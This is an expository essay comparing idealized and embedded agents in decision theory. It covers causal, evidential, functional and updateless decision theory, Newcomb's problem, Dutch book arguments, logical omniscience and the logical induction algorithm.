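# Idealized and embedded agents in decision theory

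## What is at issue between the two pictures of a rational agent?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Philosophers usually assume an agent that has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows, and is ignorant only of ordinary facts, such as tomorrow's weather. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that began with questions about the design of artificial intelligence, assume an agent with limited memory and computing time. This agent is also part of the world it acts on, where something else may copy or predict it. The two groups also disagree, sometimes sharply, about what it is rational to do in a few well-known problems.

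### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) draws the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. The only thing he can be unsure of is which game he is playing, because he can work out how any given game would respond to his button presses. He also doesn't need to think about himself, since his brain is not in the game.

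Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, and she has no controller. Her choice is an event in that world. Since she will make only one choice, it is unclear what it means to compare it with the choices she does not make. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot hold even one complete and accurate model of it. This undermines the standard account of learning, Bayesian updating, in which an agent starts with a list of fully described possible worlds, gives each a probability, and rules out those that its observations contradict.

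Demski and Garrabrant use the name "embedded" for agents like Emmy, and give them four features:

- they have no well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of the same kind of parts as their environment.

These features overlap. For example, a world much larger than the agent can contain copies of it, and copies make it hard to define the agent's output channel. If a second machine runs Emmy's program on the same inputs, it is hard to say whether her decision settles one machine's behaviour or both.

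AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an optimal learning agent, is a precise mathematical counterpart to Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it is more computationally powerful than any environment it considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because it treats its own policy as fixed, so that nothing in the environment can change it. An agent that stands outside its world in this way is usually called a "Cartesian agent".

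### Four theories of choice

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that a rational agent maximizes expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. According to the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible states of the world, then for an act A:

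EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ if A) · U(A & Sᵢ)

A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Her mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on her chances. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns numbers to this case. If she studies, she has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 1 (a pass without fun) and a 10% chance of one worth −8 (a failure without fun), for an expected utility of 0.1. If she does not, she has a 20% chance of an outcome worth 5 and an 80% chance of one worth −2, for an expected utility of −0.6, so she should study.

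Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads the "if" as ordinary conditional probability:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A & Sᵢ), where P(Sᵢ | A) = P(Sᵢ & A) / P(A)

Put in words, the agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Robert Stalnaker proposed a formula for it in 1972, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published in 1978:

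EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) · U(A & Sᵢ)

Here "A > Sᵢ" stands for "if A were performed, Sᵢ would obtain". David Lewis later reached the same verdicts with a different formula. He let each Kᵢ be a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does, and defined EU(A) as Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · U(Kᵢ & A). The probabilities in this formula are the same for every act, so an act's expected utility is no higher for being evidence that the agent is in a lucky situation.

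EDT and CDT agree in the student's case, since studying is evidence of passing only because it is a cause of passing. They disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. They ask the agent to think of her decision as the output of a computation, and to choose as if she were setting that output wherever the computation is carried out. They give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who sees one display 7336 can be confident that the other will too. In causal decision theory, the agent supposes a change in her physical act and traces its effects. FDT uses a similar formula, but she supposes a change in the output of her decision procedure and traces everything that depends on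 it, including other people's predictions. Since a given procedure has only one possible output on a given input, all but one of these suppositions are logically false, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from them.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) presents updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent is a program called from within a larger program, the world. The agent chooses its output by considering how the larger program would then run. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) formally sets out a later version, in which the agent chooses a policy, a rule that pairs each possible input with an output. Before looking at any input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible policy under its prior. It then follows the policy that scores highest.

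Dai's example, counterfactual mugging, shows the difference this makes. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask the agent for $100. On tails, they pay the agent $10,000 if a reliable predictor has determined that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gains nothing, so an agent who uses that information in the ordinary way keeps the money. But if the predictor never errs, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950 on average and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the updateless agent pays.

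FDT and UDT are closely related. Rob Bensinger's *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* describes FDT as an umbrella term for UDT-style approaches. In the conversation it records, Garrabrant separates three choices that these labels combine: whether the agent identifies with a physical body or an algorithm, whether it evaluates options by conditional probability or by something like causation, and whether it acts on its latest information or on its prior. Garrabrant regards FDT as mainly a claim about identifying with the algorithm.

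### Newcomb's problem and the twin

Newcomb's problem is the most famous case that divides these theories. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this.

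| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let dollars stand for utility. For EDT, each act is strong evidence about the prediction:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the evidential decision theorist takes one box, and with these payoffs would do so whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

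CDT treats the prediction as a past event that the agent can no longer affect. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is.

Each side has a simple argument that the other considers irrelevant. One-boxers observe that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million. Schwarz gives the two-boxers' reply that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, yet nobody concludes that flying business class would make them rich. Likewise, the one-boxers' boxes already held more money before they chose. Schwarz adds that philosophers are still far from a consensus after more than fifty years.

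Yudkowsky and Soares side with the one-boxers and arrive at the same two figures as EDT, $990,000 and $11,000, but for a different reason. The predictor has a model of the agent's decision procedure, so the agent treats the prediction as depending on that procedure's output. She would not treat something merely correlated with her choice this way. Suppose that smoking were harmless and that a lesion caused both cancer and the urge to smoke. An agent following the standard formulation of EDT would refrain, because smoking would be evidence that she had the lesion (some defenders of EDT reject this verdict). A functional decision theorist who likes smoking would smoke, since the lesion, unlike the predictor, does not model her decision procedure.

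The same structure arises without the predictor, who can look like a contrivance. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her perfect psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way, and neither can influence the other. Lewis observed in 1979 that this is a Newcomb problem for each player. Cooperating corresponds to one-boxing and the twin's act to the prediction, and with these payoffs the numbers are the same as in the table above.

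The causal decision theorist defects because defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever the twin does. If her twin is also a causal decision theorist, they leave with $1,000 each. An evidential decision theorist cooperates because cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate too. A functional decision theorist cooperates because the same procedure produces both choices, and it does better by producing cooperation.

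EDT and CDT can disagree even when the players are not perfectly alike. In Schwarz's version, the players are prisoners who either confess or stay silent, and each is 80% confident that the other will match her choice. If both confess, each serves 5 years. If both stay silent, each serves 1 year. If only one confesses, she goes free and her partner serves 8 years. The expected sentence is 4 years for confessing and 2.4 years for staying silent, so EDT favours silence, while CDT still favours confession.

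### Two idealizations that can come apart

Alexei differs from Emmy in two ways. He is logically omniscient, meaning he is certain of every truth of logic and mathematics and of everything that follows from what he knows. He also stands outside his world. An agent can have either property without the other, though the story makes them look like one.

A chess program with ten seconds to make each move is both bounded and Cartesian. It has the rules and the position, which logically determine whether White can force a win. It is bounded because it cannot finish the calculation in time, and so is uncertain about a matter of pure logic. It is Cartesian because its relation to the game is the same as Alexei's. It sends moves in through a fixed channel, and nothing on the board is a copy or a model of the program.

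If the twins had unlimited computing power and knew every theorem, each would still share a world with someone who reasons exactly as she does. The payoffs would be the same, and there would still be no causal link between the rooms. Omniscience may create a new difficulty, because such an agent might be able to deduce her own choice before making it.

Any real agent inside the physical world has a finite brain or memory, so in practice embedded agents are always bounded, which is why Demski and Garrabrant treat the two limitations together. But not every difficulty of being inside the world comes from a shortage of computing power. AIXI has no such shortage, and it still goes wrong when its world contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments that a computer could at least approximate in a certain technical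 sense. An environment that is itself running AIXI falls outside that class, so the true world is missing from AIXI's list of possibilities.

The founding texts of agent foundations differ in which of the two idealizations they drop. Dai dropped both. Dai's agent is a program inside the world, and it is uncertain of the consequences of its choices "because you're not logically omniscient". Dai left open how to handle that uncertainty and provisionally assumed that the agent has some "mathematical intuition" to consult. Yudkowsky and Soares put their agents in worlds that contain predictors and twins, but they let those agents solve their equations exactly. They study "the idealized setting" because they expect bounded agents to show similar relative strengths and weaknesses. The best-known defence of FDT therefore does not depend on the agent reasoning poorly, which makes it harder to attribute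 the whole dispute to the philosophers' assumption of logical omniscience.

### The two camps

The debate is between academic philosophers, most of whom favour CDT while a minority defend EDT, and researchers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the online forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky, Soares, Demski and Garrabrant wrote the works above at MIRI, and much of the discussion of UDT took place on LessWrong. The researchers around MIRI mostly agree that an agent should choose as if it were choosing for all its copies, but they disagree about whether conditional probabilities or something closer to causation should guide the choice.

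Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT's recommendations in the twin case and others like it are "insane". Schwarz accepts that cooperative twins do better, but suggests building agents who follow CDT and care about each other's prison sentences. Silence is then the better choice for each agent, whatever the other does.

In the exchange that Bensinger recorded, Garrabrant traces the disagreement to how people conceive of the agent, and thinks most decision theorists have not seriously considered the thought "I am an algorithm". Garrabrant also has some sympathy for the view that an updateless form of EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner, but that a real agent that pretends to be ideal is heading for catastrophe. Demski takes this danger as a sign that the ideal is the wrong one, because a proper standard of rationality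 should give sound advice to embedded agents.

These remarks raise two questions. The first is whether philosophers have good reasons for assuming logical omniscience and an outside standpoint, or have simply inherited these assumptions. A physicist who ignores friction usually knows why and can say when the omission will matter, and philosophers may be able to do the same for their idealizations. The second question is whether the idealizations explain the dispute over FDT. If they do, the two sides should disagree less once they describe the same agent.

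*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who suspects that much of the disagreement concerns which questions decision theory is supposed to answer. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) instead attributes the disagreement to the unstated metaphysical commitments of FDT's defenders, such as the idea that a choice made now can make it the case that the past was different. On either explanation, a philosopher could adopt Emmy as the model of an agent and still take both boxes.

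## Why does standard decision theory assume agents who know all of logic?

Standard decision theory implicitly assumes that an agent knows every theorem of logic because it relies on probability. An agent needs a probability for each state of the world to calculate an expected utility, and the ordinary rules of probability require it to be certain of every theorem.

### From the axioms to omniscience

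The rules are three axioms:

- no statement has a probability below 0;
- every logical truth has a probability of 1;
- if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities.

The second axiom makes the agent certain of every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved yet. The other two make her certain of whatever follows from what she knows. Suppose A entails B, so that B is true whenever A is. Then B can be true in two ways that exclude each other: along with A, or without it. By the third axiom,

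P(B) = P(A) + P(B & not-A)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(B) is at least as high as P(A). An agent who is certain of A must therefore be certain of B, however long the proof from A to B is.

How much logic the agent must know depends on the wording of the second axiom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, some versions apply only to the tautologies of propositional logic, which are true because of the way "and", "or" and "not" work. Others apply to all logical truths, or to all necessary truths. The narrowest version does not cover the digits of pi, but it is still demanding, since a truth table for a sentence with 100 simple parts has 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

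Philosophers usually end up with the widest version of this assumption because of how they represent beliefs. They start with a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be, and spread a total probability of 1 over them. The probability of a statement is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. Mathematical truths are true in every world, so each has probability 1.

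Someone who has not calculated the ten-thousandth digit of pi might give each of the ten candidates a probability of 1/10. Those probabilities would be fine for a draw from an urn of ten numbered balls, because each ball is drawn in some possible world. But pi has the same ten-thousandth digit in every possible world, so the only permissible probabilities are 1 for the right digit and 0 for the rest. The person's probabilities are therefore all wrong, even though they add up to 1, and only someone who knows the digit can tell which of them should be 1.

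The assumption can also enter through the definition of an act, before any mention of probability. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world, so two acts with the same consequences in every state are the same act. Suppose the digit is 8. A ticket that pays $100 if the digit is 8 then pays $100 in every state, just as a gift of $100 does. The ticket and the gift are therefore the same act, and the agent cannot prefer the gift, though anyone who had not calculated the digit surely would.

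### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument for accepting the axioms as rules for belief goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It assumes that someone who believes a statement to degree q will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, at a price of $q. A Dutch book is a set of such bets on which one side loses money whatever happens.

Suppose a gambler gives a probability of 0.3 to the red horse winning a race and 0.3 to the blue horse, but only 0.5 to either of them winning. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each horse for a total of $0.60, and buys from her, for $0.50, a ticket on "red or blue". If either horse wins, she collects $1 and owes $1. If neither wins, nobody owes anything, so she loses $0.10 in every case. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that with suitable limits on the bets allowed, nobody can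 make a Dutch book against a person whose betting prices obey the axioms.

For a logical truth, the bookmaker needs only one bet to guarantee that the gambler loses. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/10 to the statement that the digit is 8, and the digit is 8. The bookmaker buys a ticket on 8 from her for $0.10, and she has to pay out $1, for a loss of $0.90. This counts as a sure loss in the argument because she loses the money in every possible world.

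However, the bookmaker can exploit the gambler at the races using only her prices and some arithmetic, whereas to exploit her over pi he needs to know the digit. If he hasn't calculated it, he can buy all ten tickets for $1 and get $1 back, or buy one at random and break even on average. A bookmaker who secretly knows which horse will win can also take her money, and nobody would call her irrational for that. The usual argument treats superior knowledge of pi differently from superior knowledge of horses because it starts from the assumption that possible worlds differ about races but not about digits.

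The meaning of "sure" therefore matters a good deal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if a sure loss has to be foreseeable given what people currently know, an agent can doubt a theorem without exposing herself to one. If it has to be a loss that some mechanical procedure could identify, the argument still falls short of omniscience, because no procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. (The digit of pi is an easier case, since a long enough calculation will settle it.)

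Another difficulty arises if the gambler must quote a price on a sentence to a bookmaker who knows whether it is logically true or logically false, when she knows only that it is one or the other. If she quotes $0.50, she is certain to lose $0.50, but if she quotes $1, she loses nothing if the sentence is true and $1 if it is false. An extreme price gives her a chance of losing nothing, but if she has no idea whether the sentence is true, being half confident seems more reasonable than being certain. Her best price may therefore differ from her most reasonable degree of belief, and the argument works only if they match.

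Many defenders reply that the real fault is inconsistency and the lost money is only a symptom. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". This describes the gambler at the races, who puts one price on "red or blue" and another on a pair of tickets that together pay exactly the same. It fits less well someone who doubts Fermat's Last Theorem because she has not heard that it has a proof. She has priced one thing twice only if a ticket that pays a dollar if the theorem is true is the same option as a plain dollar. They are the same under Savage's definition of an act, but she has no way of telling that.

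*Thoughts on logical Dutch book arguments*, a post from the agent foundations community, instead supposes a bookmaker who is as ignorant of logic as the agent. The agent then has to avoid only the losses she could predict from the logical facts she has worked out so far.

### Savage and the digit of pi

Savage saw the consequence for mathematics in his 1954 text, where he remarks in a footnote that a person whose behaviour is logical "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions". He therefore doubted that the mathematician George Pólya could turn his ideas about the probability of mathematical conjectures into a truly formal theory, though he noted that de Finetti seemed more optimistic. For the 1972 edition he added a mention of the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1967 argument that a formal theory could include mathematical uncertainty.

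In the main text, Savage also includes the complete decimal expansion of pi in a list of things a person might be uncertain about, which range from the state of a particular egg to the entire history of the universe. He calls the pi example "a little anomalous", because the person could in principle remove the uncertainty just by thinking. A few pages later he points out that anyone who believed everything the axioms of mathematics imply would not need to study mathematics, and could state the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand.

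Savage did not think that people know all of logic. He called his theory crude and shallow as a prediction of behaviour, and he wanted it mainly for checking his own decisions. He gives the example of someone who considers all 32 possible results of five coin tosses equally probable, but also thinks that four or five heads is more probable than heads on both of the first two tosses. Counting the cases gives probabilities of 6/32 and 8/32, so the two opinions are inconsistent. A logically omniscient agent would never make this mistake. Savage also admits that the theory does not tell the person which opinion to give up.

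In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage used the example against his own theory. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with the theory only by calculating the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize, which Savage thought would be wasteful. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected, though he couldn't prove it, that any attempt would lead to paradox. This worry is more serious than the one in the book, where people fall short of a standard they would do well to meet, because in this case a sensible person would choose not to meet the standard.

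### Small worlds

Savage had a way of making his theory usable, though he designed it for a different problem. Taken literally, the theory requires a person to make a single decision, choosing among all possible policies for her whole life in light of every possible state of the world. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could come close to doing it. In practice, people apply the theory to what he called a small world, a simplified description that leaves out most distinctions between states.

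In Savage's example, you are making an omelette, with five good eggs in the bowl and a sixth beside it that may be rotten. The small world has two states (the sixth egg is good or rotten) and three acts: break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. He could not give a general rule for choosing a small world and considered it a matter of judgement and experience.

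He also found that a small world can lead to wrong probabilities. Its "consequences" are really uncertain prospects, whose value may depend on the events the person is betting on. Suppose a sunny year and a wet year are equally probable, and a convertible is worth 3 units in a sunny year and 1 in a wet one. A ticket that wins the car in a sunny year is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, and one that wins it in a wet year is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5. Anyone who assumed the car had a fixed value would infer from these preferences that the person gives a sunny year a probability of 3/4. Savage thought such errors would be rare, but could not find a practical test that would rule them out.

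Small worlds help with logic only indirectly, by leaving less to work out. With two states and three acts, an agent can easily see everything that follows, so assuming omniscience does little harm. But Savage builds each small world by grouping the states of a larger one. If the ten-thousandth digit of pi is the same in every state of the larger world, no grouping can produce small-world states in which it differs. Small worlds also help little with chess, where a few rules and a single position have an enormous number of consequences. Savage himself thought that nobody could plan a whole game in advance, even after the states and acts had been reduced as far as was reasonable.

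### Jeffrey and Lewis

Richard Jeffrey's theory is the standard source for evidential decision theory. Jeffrey dropped Savage's separation of acts, states and consequences and assigned both probabilities and values to propositions. In 1981, Lewis put causal hypotheses back in. Both theories still assume that agents know all of logic, because they use ordinary probabilities and treat logically equivalent propositions as interchangeable.

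Let T be any theorem and A any act. "A and T" is true in exactly the same worlds as A, so in both theories

EU(A & T) = EU(A)

Learning T can therefore never change what the agent ought to do, so she should not pay even a cent for a calculation that would establish it. Jeffrey's and Lewis's theories share this feature, so it cannot explain why their followers give opposite advice about Newcomb's problem.

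Lewis was aware of the general difficulty. According to Schwarz's *Logical omniscience*, the idea that a mind may store its information in separate fragments and fail to combine them goes back to a 1982 paper by Lewis. Jeffrey also later looked for ways to relax the requirement that agents know all of logic.

### Three different claims

People who say that decision theory "assumes logical omniscience" may mean any of three things. One is that real agents are logically omniscient. Schwarz warns against dismissing this claim too quickly, absurd as it sounds, because theorists infer degrees of belief, in the technical sense, from what people say and do. Someone walking about in a T-shirt may say she doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit only because she doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. Some apparent ignorance of mathematics may likewise be ignorance of what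 words mean.

Other cases are harder to handle this way. Suppose a weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain the mistake using only facts about the rules and the position that the player already knew. Schwarz concludes that the player has the information but fails to access it. This preserves part of the claim that people already know what follows from their beliefs, but it gives up the assumption that they can always use that knowledge, which is the part that matters for choosing a move.

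The Dutch book argument is meant to show that an ideally rational agent would be logically omniscient. Bad chess players are not evidence against this, because their mistakes show how actual people reason, not how an ideal agent would. Savage's example of wasteful calculation is a better objection, because it concerns what a person ought to do.

Theorists can also assume omniscience merely because it makes the mathematics convenient. A statistician who compares two hypotheses about a coin after twenty tosses can easily see how the hypotheses and the possible results are logically related, so it does no harm to suppose that the agent sees it too. The assumption's convenience leaves open whether rational people must be certain of every theorem, and it does not justify using the same mathematics where the logic is the hard part.

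Demski and Garrabrant are right that the agent of the standard theory, like their Alexei, is uncertain only about empirical facts. Philosophers have long recognized this idealization. Savage had made the point in print by 1954, and Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, call logical omniscience one of the most widely discussed idealizations in the Bayesian theory of belief. But philosophers still had no agreed replacement in 2021, when Elga and Rayo wrote in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that it "would be good to have" a Bayesian decision theory that doesn't assume logical omniscience, and set out to build one.

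## How can an agent be rationally uncertain about logic and mathematics?

Proposals for letting a rational agent doubt a theorem predate Savage's book. The statistician I. J. Good made one in 1950, and the philosophers Ian Hacking, Daniel Garber and Haim Gaifman later made others. Each of these proposals keeps most of ordinary probability theory but gives up some part that the theory's defenders valued. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) approached the problem from computer science in *Logical Induction*, designing an algorithm that gives every sentence of a formal language a probability and revises these probabilities as it runs.

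### Good and Hacking

A chess player can become more confident that a move wins just by thinking about it. Good called probabilities that change in this way "evolving", and later "dynamic". Someone with evolving probabilities may hold inconsistent opinions for a time, as long as she removes the inconsistencies when she finds them. The drawback is that the probability axioms no longer put much constraint on what she should believe at any given moment, because they describe the beliefs she would reach after unlimited thought.

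Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) takes up Savage's complaint about betting on a remote digit of pi. Hacking still requires a person's probabilities to be coherent at each moment, but he makes coherence depend on what she knows. A statement is possible for her as long as she does not know that it is false, and she has to be certain of a logical truth only if she knows that it is one. A set of bets then counts as a Dutch book against her only if she would lose money in every case that she cannot rule out. Someone who gives each of the ten candidates for the digit a probability of 1/10 passes this test, because for all she knows any of them could be right.

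But someone who gives 0.91 to the digit being 7 and 0.01 to each of the others passes it too. Hacking's approach requires B to be at least as probable as A only once the agent has a proof that A entails B. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly complain that it does not say how to assign probabilities before then. Hacking's rule also lets a person who has not bothered with a two-line proof doubt its conclusion as freely as someone who faces a proof of a thousand pages.

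### Garber and the problem of old evidence

In 1915, Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation from a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians have trouble explaining why this should have persuaded anyone. If a scientist already knows the evidence e, then P(e) = 1, and P(e | h) = 1 for any new hypothesis h. By Bayes' theorem,

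P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e) = P(h)

so evidence that is already known can never make a new hypothesis more probable.

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, blamed the problem of old evidence on the assumption of logical omniscience. A scientist who already knows the evidence e becomes more confident in a hypothesis h by discovering that h entails e. A logically omniscient scientist could never make that discovery, because she would see every consequence of h as soon as she thought of h. Many philosophers had accepted omniscience as a harmless simplification in a theory of how people learn from experience. Garber argued that it undermines that theory, since learning from experience often involves working out what a hypothesis implies.

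Good's evolving probabilities do not solve the problem. On this approach, a scientist who learns that h entails e sets P(e | h) to 1 and then adjusts the rest of her beliefs to fit. She can do this by raising P(h), lowering it or leaving it unchanged, and the theory does not determine which. If e is old evidence, P(e | h) is already 1, so she has nothing to adjust when she makes the discovery.

In Garber's solution, Bayesianism works less like a "scientific robot", with probabilities for everything that anyone could say in science, and more like a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the few statements that matter to her current problem. She enters h, e and "h entails e" as three separate statements. The calculator treats "h entails e" as a unit with no inner structure, so the statement could be true or false, and its probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. To tie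 the statement to its meaning, Garber adds the rule that anyone certain of both h and "h entails e" must be certain of e.

He gives a numerical example in which e is already certain:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Before the scientist learns that h entails e, the probability of h is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Afterwards, only the left-hand column remains, and the probability of h rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

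This shows that old evidence can support a new hypothesis, but not that it should. If we change the top row to 0.1 and 0.3 and the bottom row to 0.3 and 0.3, the hypothesis again starts at 0.4 and the numbers obey the same rules, but the discovery lowers its probability to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Garber proved that suitable probabilities always exist, but left it to historians to check whether Einstein and others had them. He gives up the ambition of a single set of probabilities for everything, but the scientist must still know every truth-table tautology in her small language.

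Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) also restricts the agent to a limited stock of sentences, but keeps their mathematical structure. Her probabilities need to respect only the logical relations she can establish using sentences in that stock. If she adds more sentences, perhaps to follow a longer proof, her probabilities must respect more relations and may have to change. For Gaifman, then, a person's degree of belief in a mathematical statement can depend on what else she is considering.

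### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction is an attempt at something like Garber's robot. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market that is open every day forever. For each sentence of a formal language, the market sells a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of a share is the reasoner's probability for the sentence, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%.

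The reasoner sees proofs gradually. By day n, for example, a theorem-prover might have published everything that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove in n characters or fewer. The reasoner has to assign sensible probabilities to sentences that the theorem-prover has not reached yet.

The traders are computer programs. Each day, a trader takes the prices so far as input and outputs how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

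Garrabrant and colleagues decide whether a trader is beating the market by valuing its holdings in every "world" that the published theorems have not yet excluded. A world assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". Many of these worlds are impossible, but nobody can tell yet. A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, over all days and all worlds still open at the time, are bounded below but not above. Loosely, it risks a limited amount of money and can gain without limit.

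Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader can lose at most what it spends before the proof appears. After that it gains 50 cents every day, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also exploit a market through sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "A or B" has been proved, at least one of A and B is true in every open world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

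The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. Any sequence of prices that satisfies it is called a "logical inductor". The main theorem is that for every such process of publishing proofs, some algorithm computes a logical inductor.

The criterion is a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books. A trader with one digit of pi written into its code can win $0.90 once, like the bookmaker who knew the digit, but this doesn't violate the criterion because the gain is limited. To exploit the market, a trader needs an efficient method that keeps working. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) develops a related account of fair bets on unproven mathematics, in which traders with limited computational resources look for arbitrage. MacFie thinks such probabilities would remain partly subjective.

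### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm has to set prices based on how the traders would trade, but their trades depend on the prices. To keep this circularity from becoming a paradox, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader to respond to prices continuously, so a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in its orders.

In a simple example, the market has one sentence and two traders. At price p, the first trader buys 0.2 − p shares (a negative number means that it sells) and the second buys 3 × (0.6 − p). Together they buy 2 − 4p shares, which is zero when p = 0.5. At that price the first trader sells 0.3 shares and the second buys 0.3, so together they gain nothing from the market, whether the sentence is true or false. If the traders would together buy more shares than they sell at every price, the algorithm sets the price at $1, where a buyer cannot make a profit.

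With many sentences, the algorithm has to set all their prices at once. Consider a rule that raises the price of every sentence the traders want to buy and lowers the price of every sentence they want to sell, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1. The traders respond continuously to prices, so the rule is continuous too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some list of prices unchanged. The algorithm finds a close approximation to that list by trying one list of fractions after another. It stops when the trades on day n could earn at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all days these gains add up to less than $1.

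This defeats one trader, or one fixed combination of traders, but there are infinitely many efficient traders, so the algorithm merges them into a single "trading firm" that includes more of them each day. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget plus what the trader has made so far. A trader that could have lost its whole budget in some open world has to stop. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm would too, so prices that defeat the firm defeat every efficient trader.

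### Ten cents for a distant digit

The Ackermann function, Ack(n, n), grows so quickly that its values soon become far too large to write out. For each n, consider the sentence "the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7". A program can write this sentence quickly, but proving or refuting it takes an enormous amount of time.

Suppose the market prices each of these sentences at 15 cents before it is settled. A trader sells a share of one sentence, waits for it to be settled, and then sells a share of a later one. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader takes in $150 on 1,000 settled shares and pays out about $100. By staking only a small part of its money at a time, the trader can limit its risk while its profits grow without bound. If the price is 5 cents, a trader can profit in the same way by buying. Since a logical inductor leaves no such opportunity, its price for the nth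 sentence on day n must approach 10 cents. The price moves to $1 or 0 only much later, when the theorem-prover settles the sentence.

Traders also push the prices of the ten possible digits at each position toward a total of $1. If each digit were priced at 12 cents, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.20 and eventually pay out exactly $1, making 20 cents without knowing anything about the digit.

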